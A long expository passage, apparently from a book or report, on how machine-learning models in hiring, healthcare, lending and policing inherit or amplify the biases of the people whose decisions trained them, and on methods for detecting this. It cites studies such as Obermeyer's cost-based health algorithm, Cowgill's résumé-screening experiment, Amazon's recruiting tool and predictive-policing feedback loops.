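Health care offers a well-documented case of a label that looked objective. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that such programs scored about 200 million people a year. The developers trained this one to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as a feature.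 The costs were not anyone's opinion, but they measured spending, and the health systems wanted to know who was sickest.

The researchers studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the extra care automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on enrolment, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

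A count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, and people who see doctors less may have more undiagnosed illness. But blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The program worked well by its developers' standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately has to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues give several possible reasons for the lower costs. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, Black patients may trust the health system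 less, and doctors may treat them differently.

Only some of these reasons involve anyone's preference. The cost label also resembles the third label in the hiring example. Patients who need treatment but don't get it add nothing to the cost total, just as an applicant the manager turned away counts as zero.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. All three predicted costs and illness reasonably well, but they ranked quite different patients as highest risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of the riskiest 3% when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting costs, with its riskiest 3% accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

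Doctors could overrule the program for patients below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrolled patients. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health within each band, it would have been 26.9%.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

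### Labels that answer a different question

A developer can also get the wrong label by asking people the wrong question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of collecting labels for software that decides whether something breaks a rule. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal.

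For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or pieces of text and recruited people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some people saw a list of three features, but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present in the item. The researchers recorded a violation if a person ticked any of the three. Other people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

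More items counted as violations when people described features than when people applied the rule, even though the rule prohibited exactly those features. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. It was largest where people tended to disagree. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 63% of the most disputed meals.

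People who described features had less context, because nobody had told them that the clothes were for an office or a school. When the researchers gave a third group this context, its answers still differed significantly from those of the people who applied the rule. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas a wrong description seems to hurt nobody. They did not test this explanation directly.

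Models trained on the descriptions also wrongly reported more violations than models trained on the decisions of people who had read the rule, when both were tested against such decisions. They lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had randomly corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or thrown away 50% to 95% of the data.

People were consistently lenient in close cases, but these models did not inherit that leniency. In the MIT News article *Study*, Zewe quotes the paper's senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that such models "are not even reproducing already-biased human judgments". The same could happen in recruitment. Suppose a firm asks assistants to tick résumés that show gaps in employment, and then rejects everyone with a tick. The assistants might have ignored a four-month gap if they had known that a tick would mean rejection.

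The effect on unequal treatment of groups is less clear. If a model overpredicts violations equally for everyone, the order of a ranking doesn't change, though the errors matter to each person wrongly flagged. In a preliminary comparison of online comments, switching to descriptive labels raised the rate of predicted violations by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 for those that mentioned women, a small difference. The labellers were online workers applying invented rules, and the researchers say experts might behave differently.

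### What inconsistent selectors teach a model

Random errors in the label mostly cancel out, and a model learns nothing from them, but random errors in selection are more useful. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of unknown colleges may interview one because he is in a good mood, and the firm then finds out how that graduate does. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that these errors work like small experiments, and that a model can learn from them to choose better than the recruiters did.

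In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for an interview. One type is more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers the other. Random influences, such as the weather or a sports result, sometimes push the recruiter towards the type more likely to pass. The developer sees only each candidate's type and whether the candidate passed, and candidates who were not interviewed count as not having passed.

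Suppose the better type passes 60% of interviews and the other type 30%, and the recruiter picks the better type a fraction q of the time. The model's scores then approach 0.6q for the better type and 0.3(1 − q) for the other. The firm always chooses the type the model scores higher.

| Recruiter picks the better type | Score, better type | Score, other type | Pass rate, recruiter's choices | Pass rate, model's choices |
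|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 0.30 | 0.15 | 45% | 60% |

A perfectly consistent recruiter never picks the better type, so the model copies the bias. If the recruiter picks the better type 20% of the time, the model does worse than the recruiter, because it always picks the worse type. Once the recruiter picks the better type more than a third of the time, the model always picks it. If the types were closer, with pass rates of 60% and 50%, the recruiter would have to pick the better type more than 45% of the time. The closer the pass rates are, the more inconsistent the recruiter has to be for the model to correct the bias.

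This label gives zero to everyone without an interview, and in Rambachan and Roth's analysis such a label always passes on the bias. The two results are compatible because Rambachan and Roth ask how scores change as the selectors become more biased, while Cowgill asks whether the trained model chooses better than the recruiter. In Cowgill's analysis too, more bias lowers q and therefore the better type's score. But the trained model can still choose better than the recruiter if the real difference between the candidates is large enough to outweigh the inherited bias. Even then, it underestimates the better type's advantage unless the recruiter was choosing at random.

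Cowgill also assumes that recruiters have no useful information beyond what the data contain, but the reversal occurs only if they do. Under his assumption, a developer who knew which candidates were interviewed could train on those alone and, with enough data, recover the true pass rates of 60% and 30%, even if accidental interviews were rare. In practice, recruiters probably have some useful private information and also make some random choices, so neither model describes them fully.

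Experienced recruiters may be more consistent than novices, which by this argument would make their decisions less useful for correcting a bias. Models fit past data less well where recruiters were inconsistent, so a developer who looks for the best fit will avoid the cases in which a model could improve most on the recruiters.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), a draft that adds a field experiment, also considers biased outcomes. If interviewers undervalue the better type of candidate strongly enough, no amount of inconsistency in selection will help. If 60% of the better type and 30% of the other type should pass, this happens once interviewers fail half of the better candidates who should have passed.

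### A field experiment in résumé screening

The experiment took place at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on four years of past applicants' résumés to predict who would get a job offer, counting applicants who were never interviewed as failures. The features included education, employers, skills and the words on the résumé, but not names, and generally not demographic data.

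The model scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, got an interview automatically. The usual human screeners reviewed the other half, along with everyone the model had scored lower. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't treat the model's candidates differently.

The screeners would have interviewed about half of the model's candidates anyway. The random assignment let Cowgill estimate outcomes for the 30% or so whom the model approved and the screeners would have rejected. These candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. He reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. They were 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers when negotiating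 salary. Those who took the job were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted.

The gains came from less conventional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous work experience. The model also picked more women and people from racial minorities. The candidates it picked did no better than others on general aptitude, but interviewers rated them higher on cultural fit and leadership, qualities that humans are often thought to judge well.

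These results come from one job in one location. Offers partly reflect the interviewers' opinions, so any preference they shared with past interviewers would have made the model look better. Their ratings of cultural fit have the same weakness. The productivity figures do not depend on the interviewers, but lines of code are a rough measure of a programmer's work.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the model chose well than that it did so because the recruiters were inconsistent. Cowgill writes in the introduction that the effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters were unlikely to select but had judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts, but the March 2020 draft's section on the role of noise contains only a heading. A model that just weighed the facts on a résumé better could have produced similar gains, and Cowgill found that a simple formula with a few variables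 produced 70% to 90% of the benefit.

He also found that the model's weight on a trait often had the opposite sign to its effect on candidates with that trait. A model may lower the scores of people without work experience and still increase the number of them who get interviews, if the screeners it replaces penalised inexperience even more.

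## How can an inherited preference be detected, and what has been found in practice?

Developers normally test a model by holding back some past cases during training and checking how well it predicts the labels on those cases. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training data. But the held-back labels come from the same raters, so copying the raters' preference improves the model's test result.

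Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a programme, and 50 in each group deserve a place. The panel accepts all 50 deserving men but only 30 of the deserving women. Measured against the panel's decisions, a model that reproduces all of them is 100% accurate. It also passes a common fairness check, which compares error rates between groups, because it has no errors in either group. A better model that accepted all 50 deserving women would differ from the panel's decisions on 20 of them. Its measured accuracy would be 90%, and all 20 apparent errors would favour women.

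*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on software that supports human decisions, explains that researchers typically evaluate models, people and combinations of the two against whatever labels are already in the data. This assumes that the labels reliably measure what the decision makers care about.

The admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues shows that a model's accuracy in predicting past ratings can be misleading. They added a known male advantage to real scores, then compared models based on text embeddings with models based on 396 measures that admissions officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. The embedding models predicted the biased scores more accurately, but the models based on the officers' measures predicted the original scores more accurately. Models given both kinds of features also predicted the biased scores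 better, and the original scores worse, than models given only the officers' measures.

The officers had based their scores almost entirely on those criteria, so once a model has them, the rest of the text does little to help predict the original score. But the text also indicates the applicant's sex, which helps to predict the injected advantage. Few organisations can list so completely what their raters were looking for, so this setting was unusually favourable to the criteria. In a further test, the researchers replaced the officers' scores with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses and again injected a male advantage. The models based on criteria still selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did.

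The researchers could compare the models with the original scores only because they had added the bias themselves. A developer with only the biased scores would have chosen the embeddings.

### Swapping the signs of sex or race

A correspondence test avoids the need for a right answer, because it compares two versions of the same application with each other. For a model that gives the score h(x) to an application x, the measured bias is

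bias = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

where X is an application, T(X, m) is the version altered to look like a man's, T(X, f) is the version altered to look like a woman's, and E is the average over all applications. If the male versions of three applications score 14, 12 and 15 and the female versions score 13, 12 and 13, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, and the bias is 1 point in favour of men.

Researchers developed the method to study people. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes a well-known experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names, as large an effect as eight more years of experience. Critics have asked whether employers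 were reacting to race or to the social class that the names suggested, and whether all of them noticed the names.

Models are easier to test than employers because a researcher can score both versions of every file without deceiving a recruiter or worrying that the reader was tired by the second one. The hard part is deciding what to change between versions. Isley and colleagues swapped names, pronouns and other explicit signs of sex, but kept interests and professions that are merely more common in one sex, such as ballet, nursing and engineering.

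Experiments with people also require researchers to choose what to hold constant, and holding more constant narrows the kind of discrimination they can find. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 American dealerships. The researchers gave them scripts and similar clothes, but did not try to remove differences in accent. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Accent is arguably part of what people perceive as race, and if so, removing those differences would have hidden some of the discrimination.

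If swapping the signs changes a model's score, the model is responding to those signs, because nothing else in the file has changed. A result of zero is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Isley and colleagues, the models that overvalued three mostly male majors passed the test, because swapping the signs of sex left the major unchanged. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a model gives men 3 extra points in one specialty and women 3 extra points in another, and the two specialties receive equal numbers of applications, the average is zero. A developer can also guarantee a zero by replacing all the swapped words with neutral ones before scoring, which makes the two versions identical, but the model may still be able to guess an applicant's sex from the rest of the file.

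The test also can't show where a model's response came from. Giving the same pairs of files to the original raters would help, because a preference the model inherited from them should show up in their ratings too. But those raters may have left, or may be more careful when they know they are being studied.

### Comparing scores with later outcomes

Another approach is to check whether people with equal scores later do equally well. If women who scored 70 perform as well as men who scored 75, the score underrates those women by about 5 points. Obermeyer and colleagues used this approach when they compared the health of Black and white patients whom a program had scored the same.

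The outcome used to check a system's scores has to be free of the preference being tested for, which rules out later reviews by the managers whose ratings trained the system. First-year grades are a better check on an admissions score, particularly if the markers never saw the applications, though grades measure only part of what an admissions office wants.

A more awkward problem is that outcomes are usually known only for the people who were selected. Suppose a model's scores are fair, and the quality of both men and women with a certain score is spread evenly from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. A manager then interviews them and hires men at 3 or above but women only at 4 or above. The women hired average 4.5 and the men 4.0. Comparing them would suggest that the model underrates women by half a point, although the bias came entirely from the interviews. If the manager had instead hired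 women at 2 or above, the women hired would average 3.5, and the same comparison could miss a real penalty against women in the scores.

Random selection, which Cowgill used in his résumé-screening experiment, removes this problem, at least for the people it covers. Few employers or universities are willing to select people at random, and nobody can do so for decisions already made.

### Measuring the raters when right answers are scarce

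A firm may have thousands of past decisions by its managers but no record of which ones were right. It could ask a panel of senior recruiters to assess a few hundred applications carefully, but the managers might not have seen those applications. In *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) propose training a separate model on each manager's decisions, then using it to predict how that manager would decide the panel's cases. The method relies on the tendency of models to copy their raters.

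They define a manager's bias as the gap between two true positive rates, which are the shares of qualified women and of qualified men that the manager accepts. Suppose a manager accepts 95% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, so the gap is −35 percentage points. The firm doesn't know this, and estimates it in four steps:

1. It trains a model to predict the manager's decisions.
2. It adjusts the model's cut-off for each sex so that, on the manager's own cases, the model accepts a fixed multiple, c, of the number the manager accepted. Suppose c is 0.8.
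3. It applies the adjusted model to the panel's cases. Here the model accepts 76% of the men the panel judged qualified and 48% of the women.
4. It divides the gap of −28 points by 0.8, which gives −35.

The second step keeps the firm from mistaking errors made in training for the manager's bias. Without it, the firm might blame the manager when the model accepted too few women only because it had seen few examples of them.

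The calculation is exact if, within each sex, the people the model accepts are qualified as often as the people the manager accepts. A model that accepts 0.8 times as many people as the manager then also accepts 0.8 times as many qualified people. Dong and colleagues derive this equal rate of qualification from the assumption that the model has the correct mathematical form. Goldberg's finding that models of clinical psychologists' judgments were usually more accurate than the psychologists themselves gives some reason to doubt that the rates are equal. If a model leaves out a manager's random errors, the people it accepts may be qualified more often than those the manager accepts, which would make the estimated gap inaccurate.

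Dong and colleagues tested their method in simulations that violated their assumption, using four public data sets on income, credit default, promotion and hospital readmission. For each data set, they simulated ten decision makers who accepted about 95% of qualified men and between roughly 50% and 90% of qualified women. With 100 to 400 correct answers per group, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives, which included comparing selection rates and training a model directly on the few correct answers. The data described real people, but the decisions were simulated, so the tests don't show how the method would work on real managers.

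The method also fails if the senior recruiters on the panel share the managers' preference, because their answers will contain it and the managers will look fair. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues reject the common practice of averaging many raters' answers to get a "correct" one. They suggest that experts with more time and better procedures will be less biased. This seems plausible, but a firm would have to check it.

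### Why a gap in scores does not prove inheritance

Most organisations have only the scores and perhaps each applicant's sex or race. With these, it is easiest to compare groups' selection rates, but the rates can differ without any bias. If 30% of the men who apply are qualified and 20% of the women are, accepting every qualified applicant and no one else produces a gap of 10 percentage points. Equal rates can also hide bias. Dong and colleagues give the example of the National Football League's Rooney Rule, which requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. A team could satisfy the rule by interviewing weak minority candidates and passing over strong ones.

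A correspondence test rules out differences in the rest of the file, so a gap there looks like much better evidence of inheritance. But a model can fail the test even if its labels are perfectly fair. Isley and colleagues show this in their Proposition 3, which covers linear models fitted by ordinary least squares:

bias = s · α, where α = Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y)

R is the list of features the model receives, and Y is the true, unbiased label. The list s contains the average change in each feature when the signs of sex change from female to male, and α contains the regression's weights for those features. The dot means multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results. A bias appears whenever this sum is not zero.

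Fair labels can produce such weights if the model lacks relevant information. Suppose a panel gives 2 points for experience in public service, which matters for the course. Among the applicants, 60% of women and 20% of men have this experience, and they are otherwise alike. The model's only feature is sex, R, coded as 1 for men and 0 for women. Women's average label is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 points higher than men's. If half the applicants are men, Var(R) is 0.25 and Cov(R, Y) is −0.2, so the weight is −0.2 / 0.25 = −0.8. Changing an applicant's sex from female to male increases R by 1, so the measured bias is also −0.8.

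The model therefore gives every woman 0.8 points more than an otherwise identical man, although the panel favored neither sex. A woman who has done no public service still gets the women's average of 1.2 points for it, while a man who has done it gets only 0.4 of the 2 points he earned. This is statistical discrimination of the kind Phelps described. If the developer adds public service to the features, the weight on sex falls to zero.

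This may be why the embedding model in the admissions experiment favoured the female versions of applications before Isley and colleagues added any bias. Models with more information, including past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, showed virtually no bias. The researchers suggest that the embeddings left out something relevant that was more common among women. The estimate was imprecise, so some of the gap may have been due to chance.

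The same mechanism can work against women. If men in a pool of applicants more often have some useful skill that the features don't capture, a model will give applicants lower scores for signs that they are women. In a correspondence test, this penalty would look exactly like one inherited from prejudiced raters.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of a supposedly inherited preference is open to both explanations. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes software that Amazon began building in 2014. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The software gave candidates one to five stars.

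By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system for rating job candidates did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore the particular terms it had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team working on the system.

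Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people and that the results were close to random.

The usual explanation is that the models learned from a biased hiring history. Dastin writes that they learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that when software looks for résumés like those in its training data, "reproducing the demographics of the existing workforce is virtually guaranteed".

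Whether this is right depends on the label, which Dastin does not report. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the firm hires 10% of each. In the data used to train a model on these decisions, the average label is 0.10 for both sexes, which gives the model no basis for penalising women, even though 90% of the people hired are men. If the firm had hired 10% of the men and 5% of similar women, the model would learn the firm's preference for men.

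The result is different if the developer trains the model to distinguish employees' résumés from those in a general collection. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of each, and men make up 90% of the employees and 50% of the collection. Employees' résumés are then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, of the men's résumés and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, of the women's. The model will strongly prefer men even if the firm hired both sexes at the same rate. Such a model reproduces the make-up of the workforce, as Goodman says, without inheriting a preference from any rater.

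Isley and colleagues suggest missing information as an alternative explanation. If the résumé terms left out something that mattered for the job and differed between the sexes, the models could have used words like "women's" as a proxy for it. The nearly random recommendations fit this explanation, since they suggest the models lacked much of the information needed to judge a candidate. But the explanation also requires that, among people with similar résumés, the women were weaker in whatever was missing. Isley and colleagues offer no evidence of this at Amazon, and in their own data the missing information seemed to favour women.

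Amazon could have distinguished the two explanations with its own records and staff.

| What Amazon could have done | Expected result if past hiring was biased | Expected result if information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask recruiters to rate résumés with the signs of sex swapped | They prefer the male versions | They rate both versions alike |
| Retrain the models on careful, blind reassessments of past applicants | The penalty disappears | The penalty remains |
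| Add relevant information, such as scores on a programming test | The penalty remains | The penalty shrinks or disappears |

Both causes may have contributed, and if so, each of the last two changes would remove only part of the penalty. The penalty could also have arisen by chance, because terms like "women's" must have been rare on résumés that came mostly from men, and each model weighed tens of thousands of terms. If chance were the main cause, some of the 500 models should have rewarded "women's" and others penalised it.

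### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Amazon never put its tool into full use, but many employers buy screening software from outside suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one supplier, pymetrics, from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

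The researchers applied the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact and required the difference to be statistically significant. When they pooled all the positions, no group fell below this threshold. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.32%.

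Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The researchers expect the true totals to be higher, because only about 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 did.

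Pooling results across employers' models can hide even extreme disparities. If a supplier's models recommended only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs, the overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal. An auditor who checks only the supplier's overall figures could therefore miss a preference that one employer's model had learned.

The study shows that the disparities exist, but not whether past ratings caused them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. Past judgments could have influenced the models, because earlier managers had hired these employees and the employer chose which ones to use as examples. But as in the example of the employees' résumés, a model of this type can favour a group merely because that group is common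 among employees. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and could not see how pymetrics had developed the models, so they could not tell whether the models reflected the employers' preferences, real differences in suitability, or neither. Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model, so the study measured only the disparities that remained.

To trace a disparity to managers' preferences, a researcher would need to retrain the same models with different employees as examples, such as those with the best sales figures instead of those managers picked. If the disparity shrank, the managers' choices would be a likely cause.

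### Recruiters, an AI system and both together

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared people and software at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 20 of them. Since 2023, a recommender system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or ignore. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025.

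For each set of candidates, the researchers calculated the proportion of available women who were selected and divided it by the same proportion for men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely. To compare the system with the recruiters, the researchers took as many names from the top of the system's list for each vacancy as the recruiter had contacted.

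| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio of women's selection rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the AI list | All 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Top of the AI list | 37,070 where the recruiter checked the list | 0.710 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – of these, chosen from the AI list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – of these, found in later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

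The recruiters' selections were closer to parity than the system's, and recruiters who had looked at the AI list first came closest. By contrast, Cowgill saw that machines often appeared less biased than people in the few earlier comparisons.

Recruiters chose whether to check the list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore reflect differences between the vacancies as well as any effect of the list. The comparison between 0.710 and 0.854 is more reliable because it covers the same vacancies.

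The ratios don't show how much of the gap is bias, because Kaya and Bogers compared the selected candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If many of the vacancies were for electricians, most suitable candidates would be men and the ratio would fall below 1. They also calculated ratios for the recruiters' choices within each of 87 job categories. Women were still less likely than men to be contacted in about 85% of the categories, and the ratio for electricians was 0.59. The mix of occupations therefore doesn't fully explain the recruiters' figures, but the researchers did not publish the same breakdown for the AI system.

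Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned historical biases from when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex has hidden since September 2021. Their study can't confirm this. The training data recorded whether candidates responded positively or negatively when a recruiter suggested a job, so the labels reflected candidates' opinions of jobs rather than recruiters' opinions of candidates. Past recruiters influenced the data by choosing whom to contact. Rambachan and Roth showed that bias at that stage can make a model trained on later outcomes more favourable to the group that the bias harmed. Women may also have responded less positively to the jobs recruiters suggested.

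Jobindex might be able to test the suggestion by training one model on responses from before September 2021 and another on later ones. If only the earlier model favoured men, the names and photographs would be a likely reason, provided that the vacancies and the people in the database had not changed much in other ways.

### Tracing a preference from loan officers to a model

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) came closer to tracing a preference from people to software in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*. They studied an online platform for small loans, where human evaluators decided which applicants to accept. From the platform's records, they estimated a model of the evaluators' decisions, with separate terms for a preference between men and women and for mistaken beliefs about them. They found both kinds of bias in the evaluators' decisions.

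The researchers then simulated the decisions the same evaluators would have made with one of their two biases removed, and trained algorithms on the real and simulated decisions. If two algorithms are given the same applicants and differ only in the decisions they learned from, any difference in how they treat men and women must come from those decisions. In the simulations, removing either bias from the evaluators raised the company's profits and narrowed the gap between the acceptance rates of creditworthy men and women.

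This design can separate an inherited preference from missing information because it changes the labels while keeping the features the same. It depends on an accurate model of the evaluators, since nobody observed the unbiased decisions. If that model left out something the evaluators knew about borrowers, a sound judgment could look like a bias. Hu and colleagues also found that the algorithms could show less of both biases than the evaluators whose decisions they were trained on.

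## Can a model make the preference stronger than it was?

Some systems end up more biased than the people whose decisions they were trained on. A well-fitted score only reproduces the raters' average preference. Whether that preference then gets stronger depends on how an organisation turns scores into decisions, how many decisions rely on one model, what data the system leads people to collect, and whether users' own judgments shift toward its scores.

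### Picking the likelier answer

Suppose a panel often chooses between pairs of equally good applicants, A from a famous university and B from an unknown one, and picks A 60% of the time. A model fitted to these choices gives A a probability of 0.6, which matches the panel's rate. But software that always picks the applicant with the higher probability will pick A every time. An impartial panel would pick A half the time, so this rule raises A's advantage from 10 percentage points to 50.

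A system that chose at random in proportion to its probabilities would pick A 60% of the time and leave the preference at its original size. However, it would score worse in testing, because it would agree with the panel only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while a system that always picked A would agree 60% of the time. Employers might also dislike choosing staff by lottery, though it seems a reasonable way to choose between equally good candidates.

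Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe photographs of female health workers that give no clue to whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of them are labelled "nurse", the most accurate classifier will label them all "nurse". They also cite a measured case in which 67% of the cooking scenes in a collection of photographs had a female label, and a model trained on the collection gave that label to 84%.

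A cutoff exaggerates a preference more when the labels are noisy. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these answers and, for comparison, on three other sets of labels.

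| Labels used for training | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 51% |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with a slight lean to "more sad" | 53% | 100% |

When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the best guess is always the slightly more common answer. The preference for that answer hardly matters when nearly all the labels are correct, because the faces are then enough to predict almost every case. People's answers were right 63% of the time, so the network trained on them fell between these two extremes. Random error mostly cancels out of an average score, but it leaves more cases close to the cutoff, where a small preference can determine the answer.

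A cutoff can also remove a preference. Suppose B is clearly the better applicant, and an impartial panel would choose A 20% of the time while the biased panel chooses A 40% of the time. The model picks B every time, so the bias disappears from these decisions. The cutoff therefore exaggerates the preference in close cases, which matter most when there are few places. Ranking applicants and taking the top few also works like a cutoff, which is how the share of women admitted in the experiment by Isley and colleagues could fall to effectively zero.

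### One rule instead of many raters

Suppose 60% of recruiters reject anyone from an unknown college. A graduate of that college who applies to ten firms, each with its own recruiter, has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of ten rejections, or about 0.6%. If all ten firms use one model that follows the majority, they will all reject the graduate. Even if the model rejected only 60% of such graduates, those it rejected would be turned down by all ten firms if every firm used the same score.

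The pymetrics records contain some evidence of this. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. Part of the excess arose because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. By contrast, in an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce.

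The people whom every model rejected may still have been suitable for some work. When the researchers simulated applications to every position, each person got at least one recommendation. But repeated rejection doesn't prove an inherited preference, since an applicant may lack something that many jobs require.

### Retraining on data the system helped to create

Developers often update a model with recent data, and some of those data may exist only because of the model's earlier predictions. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The loop has four steps:

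1. Officers record more crime in the areas they patrol most.
2. Software trained on the records predicts more crime in those areas.
3. The police send more patrols there.
4. The officers find more crime, and their new records go into the next round of training.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this on drug crimes in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a large supplier of predictive policing software, and compared police records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

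So far, the algorithm had only reproduced an imbalance in the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study did not use PredPol's own predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because finding more crime in targeted areas would distort the records even if they were representative at first. This is right, but the study assumed that increase and did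 not measure it, so it shows what would follow if patrols did find more crime.

### When the loop runs away and when it settles

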